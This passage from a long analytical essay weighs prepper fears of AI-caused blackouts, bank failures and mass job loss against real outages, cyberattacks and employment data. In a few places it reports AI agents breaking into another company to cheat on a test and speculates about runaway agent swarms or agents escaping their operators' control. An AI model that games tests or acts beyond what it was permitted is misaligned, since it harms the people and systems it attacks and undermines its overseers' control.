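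Rawles doesn't need to rely on his 0.001 percent figure. He says he believes the risk is much greater, and even the skeptical superforecasters put it 400 times as high, at 0.4 percent. At that probability, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is about 33 million, and at the specialists' 3 percent it is nearly 250 million. Expected losses that large would justify costly precautions in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without a rule against every risk. Ord estimated in 2020 that humanity spent less than 0.001 percent of the world's economic output on reducing existential risks of all kinds.

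## Blackouts and bank failures caused by AI cyberattack

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought an AI catastrophe with survivors was at least three times as likely as extinction. A long blackout would be a catastrophe of that kind, and preppers buy food, water and generators to prepare for one.

The prediction has five stages. AI finds weaknesses in software faster than people can repair them. Attackers, or AI agents that nobody controls, then strike power, banks, water and communications at about the same time. Engineers fail to restore service for weeks or months. Shops run out of food, because trucks, tills and refrigerators all depend on the systems that have failed. Finally, hungry people attack one another and the police can't keep order.

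### An older scenario with a new trigger

AI appears only at the start of this scenario. Well before 2023, preppers had worked out what would follow a long power failure, which they call "grid-down".

The best-known version of the blackout scenario is *One Second After*, a 2009 novel by the historian William Forstchen. An enemy explodes nuclear weapons high above the United States, and the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can burn out electronics, cuts off power across the country. In a small North Carolina town, diabetics die when their insulin runs out, food runs short, and the townspeople fight off an armed gang. Most Americans die within a year.

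At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland congressman who had read an advance copy of the novel, said that 90 percent of the population dies in it and asked whether that was an exaggeration. William Graham, who chaired a government commission on the threat from electromagnetic pulses, replied that a rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population. People have since quoted the 90 percent figure as the commission's own finding, but it came from the novel, and Graham supported it with a rough guess.

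In other accounts, hackers rather than a bomb cause the blackout. National Geographic's film *American Blackout* (2013) depicted ten days without power after a cyberattack. In *Lights Out* (2015), the former television anchor Ted Koppel argued that such an attack was likely and that the government had no real plan for the aftermath.

AI changes who could start the collapse. A nuclear pulse attack requires a government with missiles, and a serious attack on a grid has usually required a team of experts and months of work. If an AI model can supply the expertise, a small criminal group could attempt a grid attack, and runaway AI agents could cause one by accident. But AI doesn't change how long it takes to replace a transformer or how many days of food a city holds. Preppers who have become more worried since 2023 have good reason to think an attack is more likely, but little reason to change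 their minds about what would follow.

### What people in the AI industry expect

Dario Amodei forecast a lasting botnet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September 2026. Ma (2026) quotes the forecast in full in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents could soon be capable of taking over "the entire internet", not just the "large parts" in Rai's summary. He thought the damage might be hundreds of billions of dollars at first and would grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

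Amodei was extrapolating from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In a passage in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he called them a "fanatically devoted collective" and argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), he believed that slowing down to allow even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

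He forecasts what a swarm might be able to do, and he measures the harm in money. Hurricane Katrina cost about $200 billion in today's dollars, so the initial damage he has in mind equals that of one or a few Katrinas. Katrina wrecked a city, but the rest of the country kept working and sent help.

Four weeks later, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders, whom Curi doesn't name, expected a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

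The executives' list of targets is almost the same as the preppers', but the executives were planning for a revolt by the public and politicians. They assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI after the midterm elections, and they put most of their effort into educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that might follow. This focus on lobbying suggests that they did not expect the food supply to fail for three months.

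*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article, collects objections that security specialists raised within days of Amodei's forecast. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they could become reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, thought seizing the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs across so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of computing power, which is minimal for an ordinary botnet. If a swarm uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model can cut off access, and if it uses a free one, the attackers have to pay for the computers.

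Notch is right that Amodei skipped the steps in between. "Far-fetched" is too strong, though, after a summer in which a swarm broke into another company, even if only to cheat on a test. Lee's point about cost is better, but it weakens as computing gets cheaper, and agents that steal passwords might also steal computing time.

Two specialists in Sabin's article took Amodei's side. One, Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, said that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers to have a global impact. An accident has already shown how a failure at one supplier can spread. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That day, airlines canceled flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some banks and broadcasters went offline. The power stayed on, and nearly all the computers were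 working again within ten days.

### Whether AI finds weaknesses faster than people repair them

The clearest sign of a jump in hacking ability came from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. A few weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic post that described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The post predicted a wave of models that could exploit weaknesses in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations rather than the public, so that they could find and repair holes in their own software first.

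A company has reasons to describe its product in such terms, so an outside check matters. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Finding a flaw means noticing that a program mishandles some input, while exploiting it means writing an attack that works. Epoch's result is less reassuring than it might sound, because organizations already have long lists of known flaws they haven't repaired, and an attacker who can quickly exploit one of those doesn't need to find a new one.

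Hackers already use AI. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That November Anthropic disclosed the first documented cyberattack carried out largely by AI, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI agent. People still chose the targets, so the attack was not fully automated, but it came close to what the British centre had considered unlikely.

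In August 2026 more than 100 companies and other organizations signed an open letter about the threat of AI cyberattacks. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard among the signatories. The signatories said hospitals and water treatment plants were at risk, and asked AI companies to give such organizations their best models for defense. Some signatories sell security products and would profit from the alarm, but Visa and Mastercard would not, and they have a lot to lose from raising a false alarm about the safety of payments.

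Jen Easterly, who used to run the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that AI is "scaling existing weaknesses" in insecure software and brittle systems rather than creating entirely new risks. If she is right, the first stage of the prediction is largely true, and it was partly true before AI because many owners of old equipment never repaired it.

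### The attack on French supermarkets

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took control of old refrigeration systems at about 700 food businesses in France. The stores had central controllers connected to the internet so that contractors could check temperatures remotely, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. The attackers changed the settings to trigger prolonged defrosting, which heated the freezers. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). At least 15 fires broke out.

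Jeremy Beziaud, who manages an Intermarché in Normandy, found his freezers at 40°C and a ventilator in the fish room at 70°C. His equipment was running again later that day, but he threw out €3,000 worth of food and expected restocking to take nearly a week. Other stores must have lost much more, since Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques* puts total food losses at several tens of millions of euros, or roughly €30,000 or more per site. More than nine in ten of France's about 10,000 supermarkets were unaffected.

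The flaws in the controllers had been known for more than a year, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés*, and the supermarket chains soon blamed their maintenance contractors. Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer, told AFP that most of the affected controllers were old models that no longer received security updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). The company had long advised supermarkets to replace them. In mid-October, Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* found no confirmed evidence that AI was involved. French investigators later described ordinary methods, such as using a search engine that lists devices exposed to the internet.

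Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed responsibility for the refrigeration attacks on 4 November, though Lazzaroni (2026), in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos*, noted that nobody had proved their involvement. Five days later France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard called Shahid Kaveh, citing traces of Farsi and computer addresses linked to Iran. Some Iranian media called the accusation baseless. The French report covers only October. Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) describes a second wave in early November that hit businesses in at least 11 European countries, including British meat suppliers and French blood service sites. Staff at the blood sites noticed the rising temperatures in time to save the stock. The pro-Russian groups may have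 been involved in this second wave.

The fridge cyberattacks give preppers some support. Hackers used software alone to damage equipment in hundreds of places at once, and their target was food. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the same hackers were also targeting equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, so they were targeting both food and power, though on a small scale. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, responded by warning that AI-powered attacks could plausibly target power, banking and water within a year.

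The attack worked because hundreds of stores had bought the same few controllers and left them open to the internet, so one method was enough for all of them. CISA and the FBI responded by urging companies to take their refrigeration controllers off the internet.

### Striking everything at once

Shahid Kaveh and its forerunners have also attacked water systems. American officials say the unit is the group they knew as CyberAv3ngers, which broke into controllers at several water utilities in 2023, often by using default passwords that nobody had changed. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, staff switched the affected pumping station to manual operation, and customers kept their water. In August 2026 hackers affiliated with Iran hit more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota, according to TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking*, and a British power plant went offline for several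 days in an attack also blamed on Iranians. Grid operators keep enough spare generation to cover the sudden loss of a large plant, so losing one needn't cause a blackout.

In the preppers' second stage, power, banks, water and communications all fail together. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects a huge attack, but only on a few targets or one industry. He told Axios that it "makes no sense to burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything". His argument depends on good attacks being scarce and expensive, and it may not hold for long because AI is making them cheaper.

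The attackers' motives are a better reason for doubt. Criminals want victims who can pay, and they need working banks to get the money. A government might want to paralyze an enemy, but General Paul Nakasone, the former head of US Cyber Command, said that any state attacking the United States directly would have to expect a response outside cyberspace as well. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have got into American critical infrastructure but so far haven't switched it off. Iran's willingness to burn food in France shows that the threat of retaliation doesn't prevent every attack, but attacking refrigerators is much less serious than shutting down a national grid. The most plausible setting for a simultaneous strike is therefore a war between major powers, in which a blackout would be one of several dangers.

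Nakasone raised the possibility that a country could break into systems that supply food and water, then lose control of its AI agent and cause an outage by accident. The experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. An accident could spread quickly, as the CrowdStrike update did, but it seems unlikely to disable the power, the banks and the water supply and also keep engineers from repairing them.

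### Banks that go offline and banks that fail

Preppers often speak of cyberattacks wiping out the banks. A bank fails when it can't pay what it owes, which is a different problem from its website going down. In April 2018 the British bank TSB botched a move to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts, some of them for weeks. The episode cost the bank about £330 million, but it survived and nobody's savings disappeared.

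Recent attacks using AI have targeted data. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial organizations in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of customers. Two banks were reportedly breached. The customers may be defrauded, but the banks stayed open.

It would be much worse if attackers corrupted the records of who owns what. Banks keep several copies for that reason, and since 2015 many American institutions have joined Sheltered Harbor, whose members store a protected copy of customer accounts every night. An attacker would have to corrupt the copies as well, or change the data so slowly that nobody noticed until the good copies were gone.

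A cyberattack that couldn't destroy a bank directly could still frighten its customers into a run. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, with no cyberattack at all. If several large banks went offline together, many people would want to withdraw their money as soon as the systems came back. Governments can stop a run by guaranteeing deposits and lending banks cash, as the American government did the weekend after the run on Silicon Valley Bank. While the banks were offline, people without cash would struggle to buy groceries, which is a good reason to keep some at home.

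### Why a long outage is much harder to cause

The first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout hit Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Russian hackers had broken into the networks of three regional power companies months earlier through infected emails. On the afternoon of the attack, they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off roughly 225,000 customers. They also flooded a call center with fake calls and damaged the devices that let operators control the substations remotely.

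Crews restored power within six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Two months later the control centers still weren't fully working, but homes had electricity because people were operating the grid manually. A grid operator can lose its computers for much longer than its customers lose power.

Manual control may help less in richer countries. American utilities rely more on automation and may not have enough trained staff to run everything by hand. But the United States has three largely separate grids and about 3,000 electric utilities, which use different equipment and software. An attacker who learned everything about one company would have to start again on many of the others. AI could do much of that studying, so this protection will shrink, but attackers would still have to get into each network unnoticed.

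Restarting a grid after a total blackout is slow because most power plants need electricity to start. Operators begin with plants that can start on their own, often hydroelectric ones, then build small islands of working grid and join them once they are synchronized. If they connect too many customers too early, the island collapses and they have to begin again. When Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power on 28 April 2025, operators restarted the grid in well under a day, helped by undamaged equipment and electricity from France and Morocco. In February 2021 the Texas grid came within about five minutes of total failure, and its managers said afterwards that a restart might have taken weeks.

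A blackout can last for months when equipment is destroyed and nobody has a spare. Large transformers weigh hundreds of tons and are built to order, so a utility may wait two years or more for one. Hackers can, in principle, destroy equipment. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton generator with a short program that opened and closed its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Russian hackers seem to have tried something similar in Kyiv in December 2016. According to the security company Dragos, they meant to disable the devices that protect equipment, so that crews would cause damage when they turned the power back on. The attempt failed, and the outage lasted about an hour.

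The best evidence for the preppers' third stage is an internal study for the US federal energy regulator, which The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2014. The study concluded that saboteurs could black out the whole country by destroying nine key substations on a hot summer day. According to a memo, the blackout would last at least 18 months if they also destroyed a transformer factory. The study was about physical attacks such as gunfire or bombs. To do the same with software, attackers would have to destroy large transformers at many well-guarded sites before anyone disconnected them, and no hacker is publicly known to have done this at even one site.

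AI could also make repairs harder because agents don't get tired, and a swarm might keep breaking in while engineers were still cleaning up. The agents OpenAI was testing recovered within days when staff rebuilt the service the agents were using. Unlike a software company, a utility can disconnect the computers and send out crews, as the Ukrainians did.

### Thirty days, ninety days and real outages

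Preppers commonly plan for 30 or 90 days. Ellis set the threshold for a "resilient citizen" at 31 days, and Floyd, in Mills's study, had enough food for 90 to 180 days. The table compares those periods with some of the most serious outages since the 1990s.

| Event | Cause | Who lost service | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv, 2016 | Cyberattack | About a fifth of the city's power | About an hour |
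| Western Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | 225,000 power customers | Up to six hours |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Voltage surge | Nearly the whole mainland | Under a day |
| Northeastern US and Ontario, 2003 | Software fault and overgrown trees | 50 million people | Mostly two days, four in places |
| Moore County, North Carolina, 2022 | Gunfire at two substations | 45,000 power customers | Four days |
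| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | Cyberattack on office computers | Nearly half the East Coast's fuel supply | About five days |
| Kyivstar, Ukraine, 2023 | Cyberattack | 24 million mobile phone customers | About eight days |
| Quebec, 1998 | Ice storm | Over 3 million people | Up to five weeks |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane Maria | Nearly the whole island | Up to 11 months |

None of the cyberattacks caused an outage much longer than a week, and the power cuts they caused lasted only hours. Only the two storms caused outages of more than 30 days, and only Maria's lasted more than 90. These outages were so long because ice and wind had brought down thousands of miles of line, which crews had to rebuild pole by pole.

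A cyberattack can harm a company for longer than it harms its customers. The 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer disrupted its online services for four months, but shoppers could use other retailers, whereas electricity customers cannot switch to another power line.

All these events were local or regional. Crews came to Quebec and Puerto Rico from places that still had power, and a national blackout would leave fewer such places. Past outages can't rule out a national blackout of 90 days, because nobody has ever had to repair one. They do suggest that two weeks of supplies would have covered almost every outage that hackers have caused, with plenty left over.

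### Empty shops and public order

Panic buying can empty shops long before supplies run out. The hackers who attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 infected its office computers, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers then rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry, many in places that otherwise had enough fuel for several more days. Supermarkets would also be vulnerable to panic buying, since they keep little stock and depend on daily deliveries. The 2025 attack on the Co-op, a British retailer, left some of its stores short of fresh food even without panic buying.

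Whether a blackout leads to disorder depends on more than the loss of power. New York lost power for about a day in July 1977, and looters and arsonists damaged more than 1,600 shops. When the city lost power for about as long in August 2003, people directed traffic and held barbecues to use up their thawing meat. The 1977 blackout came during a fiscal crisis, after the city had laid off many police officers. Neither blackout lasted long enough to show how people would behave if they went hungry.

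Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria is the closest real case to the long blackout that preppers predict. Researchers commissioned by its government estimated about 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after the storm, and the long loss of power and medical care contributed to them. That is about one in a thousand people, compared with nine in ten in Forstchen's novel. Prepper writers would call Puerto Rico a poor test because it had federal aid, cargo ships and flights to Florida, but its government and neighborhoods also kept working through months without electricity.

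Mainstream experts also take seriously the early stages of the collapse that preppers predict. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Axios that an attack on a scale nobody has seen was "assured", perhaps in one year or in five. Rai reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that major incidents could come as early as 2027 if security didn't improve. Rai also covers a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 AI experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years at 12 percent, even with practical precautions.

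The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion, so Amodei's botnet would qualify even if nobody went hungry. None of these people forecasts 90 days without power or a breakdown of public order. Both would first require a failure to repair the grid, the stage for which past cyberattacks provide the least evidence.

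## Mass job loss and economic collapse

Some preppers expect mass job loss to cause society to collapse, even without a blackout or an attack. In this scenario, companies replace workers with AI. Without their incomes, the workers spend less and stop repaying their loans, so shops close and banks fail. Tax revenue falls just as millions of people need help, and unrest follows.

Rawles passed on an early version of this prediction in 2023, when he reprinted an article in his Skynet post by D.C., a reader who had worked in dentistry all his adult life. D.C. did not expect things to turn out well over the next two to ten years, and warned that automation could destroy 800 million jobs by 2030. He advised people to get out of debt, buy solar panels and build a cabin somewhere remote.

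In a later SurvivalBlog post, Rawles writes that AI is "wiping out entire categories of office jobs". His youngest son expects to finish a computer science degree in 2027, and Rawles has told him to aim for software design rather than programming, or he'll be "another buggy whip maker". He also predicts an "economic tipping point" by 2033. But the decades-long depression he describes there would come from shutting down the power grids to stop an AI, not from unemployment. The buggy whip comparison is also mild, because although whip makers lost their trade when cars replaced carriages, car factories, garages and filling stations soon employed far more people than the carriage trade had.

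Todd, the Christian prepper who hosts RYF Podcast's *The AI Apocalypse You Weren't Talking About*, thinks Christian preppers are right to prepare for physical threats but underestimate AI. The episode's blurb describes a collapse that reaches "every white-collar office in America". Neil McCoy-Ward, another podcaster, talks of 20 to 25 percent unemployment, a "death spiral" and perhaps another Great Depression. Prepper Life's *How to Prepare for AI* gives calmer advice. It asks families how much of their income depends on work at a screen, and tells those with a high score to build an emergency fund and learn one new skill.

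### Two essays from February 2026

Much of the current fear dates from February 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, posted an essay on X comparing the moment with February 2020, when a few people worried about a virus overseas and everyone else thought they were overreacting. The essay had 65 million views within two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a skeptical reply on Substack.

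In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), the shorter version that Fortune published, Shumer wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job. He would describe an app to an AI, leave for four hours and come back to a finished product. He expected lawyers, accountants, doctors and customer service staff to have the same experience within one to five years. Factory workers displaced by earlier waves of automation could retrain for office work, but Shumer argued that this option is disappearing because AI keeps improving at whatever people retrain for.

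Programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can run the code and immediately check whether it works. Nobody can test a legal argument or a diagnosis that way, and somebody has to take responsibility when it is wrong. Shumer partly conceded this, listing licensed professions and work that requires physical presence as slower to change. In their reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with him about the technology but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

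He advised readers to save money, be careful about new debt and spend an hour a day practicing with AI. He didn't tell anyone to store food, but preppers still read the essay, and the newsletter The AI Prepper lists it among the things that led to its first issue.

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), published by the small investment research firm CitriniResearch eleven days after Shumer's essay appeared in Fortune, describes the steps to collapse that the preppers had left out. It is written as a memo from June 2028, looking back on a crisis. In this scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. People like her cut their spending, so the companies that sell to them cut staff too. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent, the stock market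 has fallen 38 percent and investors have begun to doubt the safest mortgages.

CitriniResearch called this "a scenario, not a prediction", but it still frightened investors. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's market dip might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Within days, economists responded that productivity booms fuel growth rather than end it, as Cingari (2026) summarized in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, was harsher and accused the essay's fans of ignoring basic economics, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

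### Where the 800 million jobs came from

D.C.'s figure comes from *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, a 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm. The researchers divided more than 800 occupations into separate activities and estimated how quickly employers in 46 countries might automate them. They gave a range of scenarios for 2030:

| Speed of automation | Workers who would have to find other work by 2030 |
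|---|---|
| Slowest | About 10 million, close to none |
| Middle | About 400 million |
| Fastest | About 800 million |

D.C.'s "as many as 800 million" is accurate, but he left out the other rows and the second half of the title. The researchers also expected rising incomes, aging populations and new buildings and infrastructure to create between 555 million and 890 million jobs over the same period. They thought there would be enough work for everyone in most scenarios, but they worried about the transition, in which up to 375 million people might have to move to a completely different kind of occupation.

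D.C. also wrote that as many as 70 percent of jobs in retail, hospitality and manufacturing were at risk, according to the same report. This looks like a garbled version of an earlier McKinsey estimate that machines could technically take over 73 percent of working time in hotels and restaurants, and a smaller share in factories and shops. That estimate covered working time rather than jobs, and it included work that might not be profitable to automate.

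The simplified number was circulating long before D.C. used it. Gray (2017) opened *The robots are coming*, an article for the World Economic Forum, by saying that 800 million workers might lose their jobs, without mentioning a fastest scenario at that point.

McKinsey also made the estimate five years before ChatGPT, when researchers thought creative and professional work would be among the last to be automated. In June 2023, three months after D.C.'s article, McKinsey estimated that half of all work could be automated by 2045, about a decade earlier than it had previously projected. Changes in employment since then are a better guide to the current risk to office jobs than the 800 million figure.

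### Whether AI is replacing workers

American unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, while economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The biggest losses were in hotels, restaurants and bars, followed by transport and warehousing and by government. A wave of AI layoffs would not be expected to start in any of these sectors.

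A low unemployment rate can hide people who have given up looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the labor force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier. Even if all of those people were counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6 percent. Many of them probably retired, and immigration has fallen. The number of people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job also fell by 547,000 in November, whereas a hidden wave of layoffs would have raised it.

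Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, because companies may prefer to tell shareholders that AI caused the layoffs than admit they hired too many people. It could also be too low, because a company can replace workers without announcing it. The true number would have to be dozens of times higher to be a significant share of the national total.

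Slower hiring is a bigger problem than layoffs. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say companies never filled these positions, and name AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the hiring spree of 2021 and 2022 are other possible causes.

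The best evidence that AI is responsible for some of the gap comes from payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work with people the same age in other occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell about 11 percent in the first group and grew about 10 percent in the second. This left the first group 19 percent behind, up from 15 percent a year earlier. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment held steady or rose in jobs where people use AI as an aid rather than a substitute.

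Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and part of it began before most people had heard of ChatGPT. *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (Olson, 2026) cites a Yale Budget Lab analysis that found no clear link between AI exposure and employment through August 2025, and a New York Fed study of job postings that found little sign of an AI-driven drop in demand. By contrast, researchers at the International Monetary Fund reported in January 2026 that employment in vulnerable occupations was 3.6 percent lower after five years in regions where employers wanted more AI skills.

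Some of this disagreement is about how to decide which jobs are exposed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, describes a comparison of five measures by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Two are based on what workers ask AI to do, and the others on what it might do or on job advertisements. The measures differ most on jobs often called doomed, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

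Shumer had repeated Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In July, Fortune (2026) judged that the data undermined the size and timing of that forecast. The article discussed an essay by Peter McCrory, an economist at Amodei's company, who nevertheless noted weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs. The five years have not yet passed, and the fall of about 11 percent among young workers in exposed occupations is not negligible.

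If companies were getting the same work done with far fewer people, output per hour would be rising fast. In the CitriniResearch scenario, it grows at rates not seen since the 1950s. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

### How far spending would fall

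If many workers do lose their jobs, the effect on spending depends on how many there are, how much pay they lose and how much of it the government replaces. If a tenth of workers lose three-quarters of their pay, as the product manager did, total pay falls by 7.5 percent. If benefits replace 40 percent of that loss, total income, including benefits, falls by 4.5 percent. The table assumes that everyone starts on the same pay and spends all of it.

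| Who loses what | Fall in spending, no support | Support replaces 40% of the loss | Support replaces 80% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of workers lose all their pay | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% of workers lose three-quarters | 7.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 25% of workers lose all their pay | 25% | 15% | 5% |

In reality, white-collar workers earn more than average, so their job losses would do more damage, and if they earned twice the average, the figures would double. According to CitriniResearch, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. When they spend less, workers such as waiters and builders also earn less. But people with savings could keep spending for a while, and pensions and investment income would continue.

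The example leaves out what happens to the money that companies save. Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, made this the center of his reply, *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He accepted that AI might wipe out whole industries, as streaming wiped out video rental shops. But if AI makes things cheaper, other people's incomes go further and they buy more. He couldn't think of a case in which technological disruption by itself had caused an economic crisis. The exception would be if the losers were deep in debt and had to cut their spending more sharply than the winners increased theirs, but he saw no evidence of that.

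Krugman was a little unfair to the CitriniResearch scenario. He read it as mainly about middlemen such as DoorDash, but layoffs drive it from start to finish. He also passed quickly over its best point, which is that machines spend nothing on themselves. If most of the gains go to a few shareholders who are already rich, they may save much of the money, and spending could fall short for a time.

Part of the predicted shift of income away from workers has already happened. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share had been slowly falling for decades before AI chatbots came into wide use.

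When spending falls short, central banks normally cut interest rates. The Federal Reserve's rate is close to 4 percent, which leaves plenty of room to cut, but in December it was preparing to raise the rate because prices were rising too fast. CitriniResearch had imagined frightened investors pushing the interest rate on ten-year government bonds down from 4.3 toward 3.2 percent late in 2026. On 4 December the actual rate was 5.04 percent. The scenario puts its worst months in 2027 and 2028, so it could still come true, but so far the bond rate has risen instead of falling.

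Interest rate cuts might not be enough if AI had made people's skills worthless. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in February 2026 that the Fed might not be able to reduce unemployment caused by AI without raising inflation. In that case Congress would have to act, and it can send people money directly. It did so in 2020. Unemployment reached 14.8 percent that April, but Americans' total disposable income rose because benefits and relief checks more than made up for lost wages.

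### Banks and public finances

McCoy-Ward's 25 percent unemployment matches the Great Depression. The CitriniResearch scenario, which is the more careful of the two, is much closer to 2008.

| | CitriniResearch, June 2028 | 2007 to 2009 | 1929 to 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10.2%, still rising | 10% | About 25% |
| Fall in share prices | 38%, with 57% feared | 57% | About 86% |
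| Fall in national output | A recession, size not given | 4% | About 26% |
| Federal tax receipts | 12% below forecast | Down 17% in one year | Down by about half in two years |
| Failed US banks | None mentioned | About 165 | About 9,000 |

Early in the Depression, the United States had no federal unemployment insurance or deposit insurance, so a family could lose its wages and its savings in the same month. Today the federal government insures deposits up to $250,000 per person at each bank.

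Large banks should also survive the losses in the scenario. Every year, the Federal Reserve estimates how they would cope with a severe recession. In 2025 it assumed 10 percent unemployment and a one-third fall in house prices, and estimated that the 22 banks tested would lose about $550 billion but stay above their minimum capital requirements. In the CitriniResearch scenario, house prices have fallen 11 percent in San Francisco and less in Seattle and Austin.

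The scenario is more convincing about lenders that the test doesn't cover. Investment firms have lent heavily to software companies and own life insurers that put customers' annuity money into those loans. If AI ruins the software companies, ordinary savers bear the losses, and regulators may find out late who owes what to whom. An AI shock could plausibly become a financial crisis this way, even if it starts with far fewer layoffs than preppers expect.

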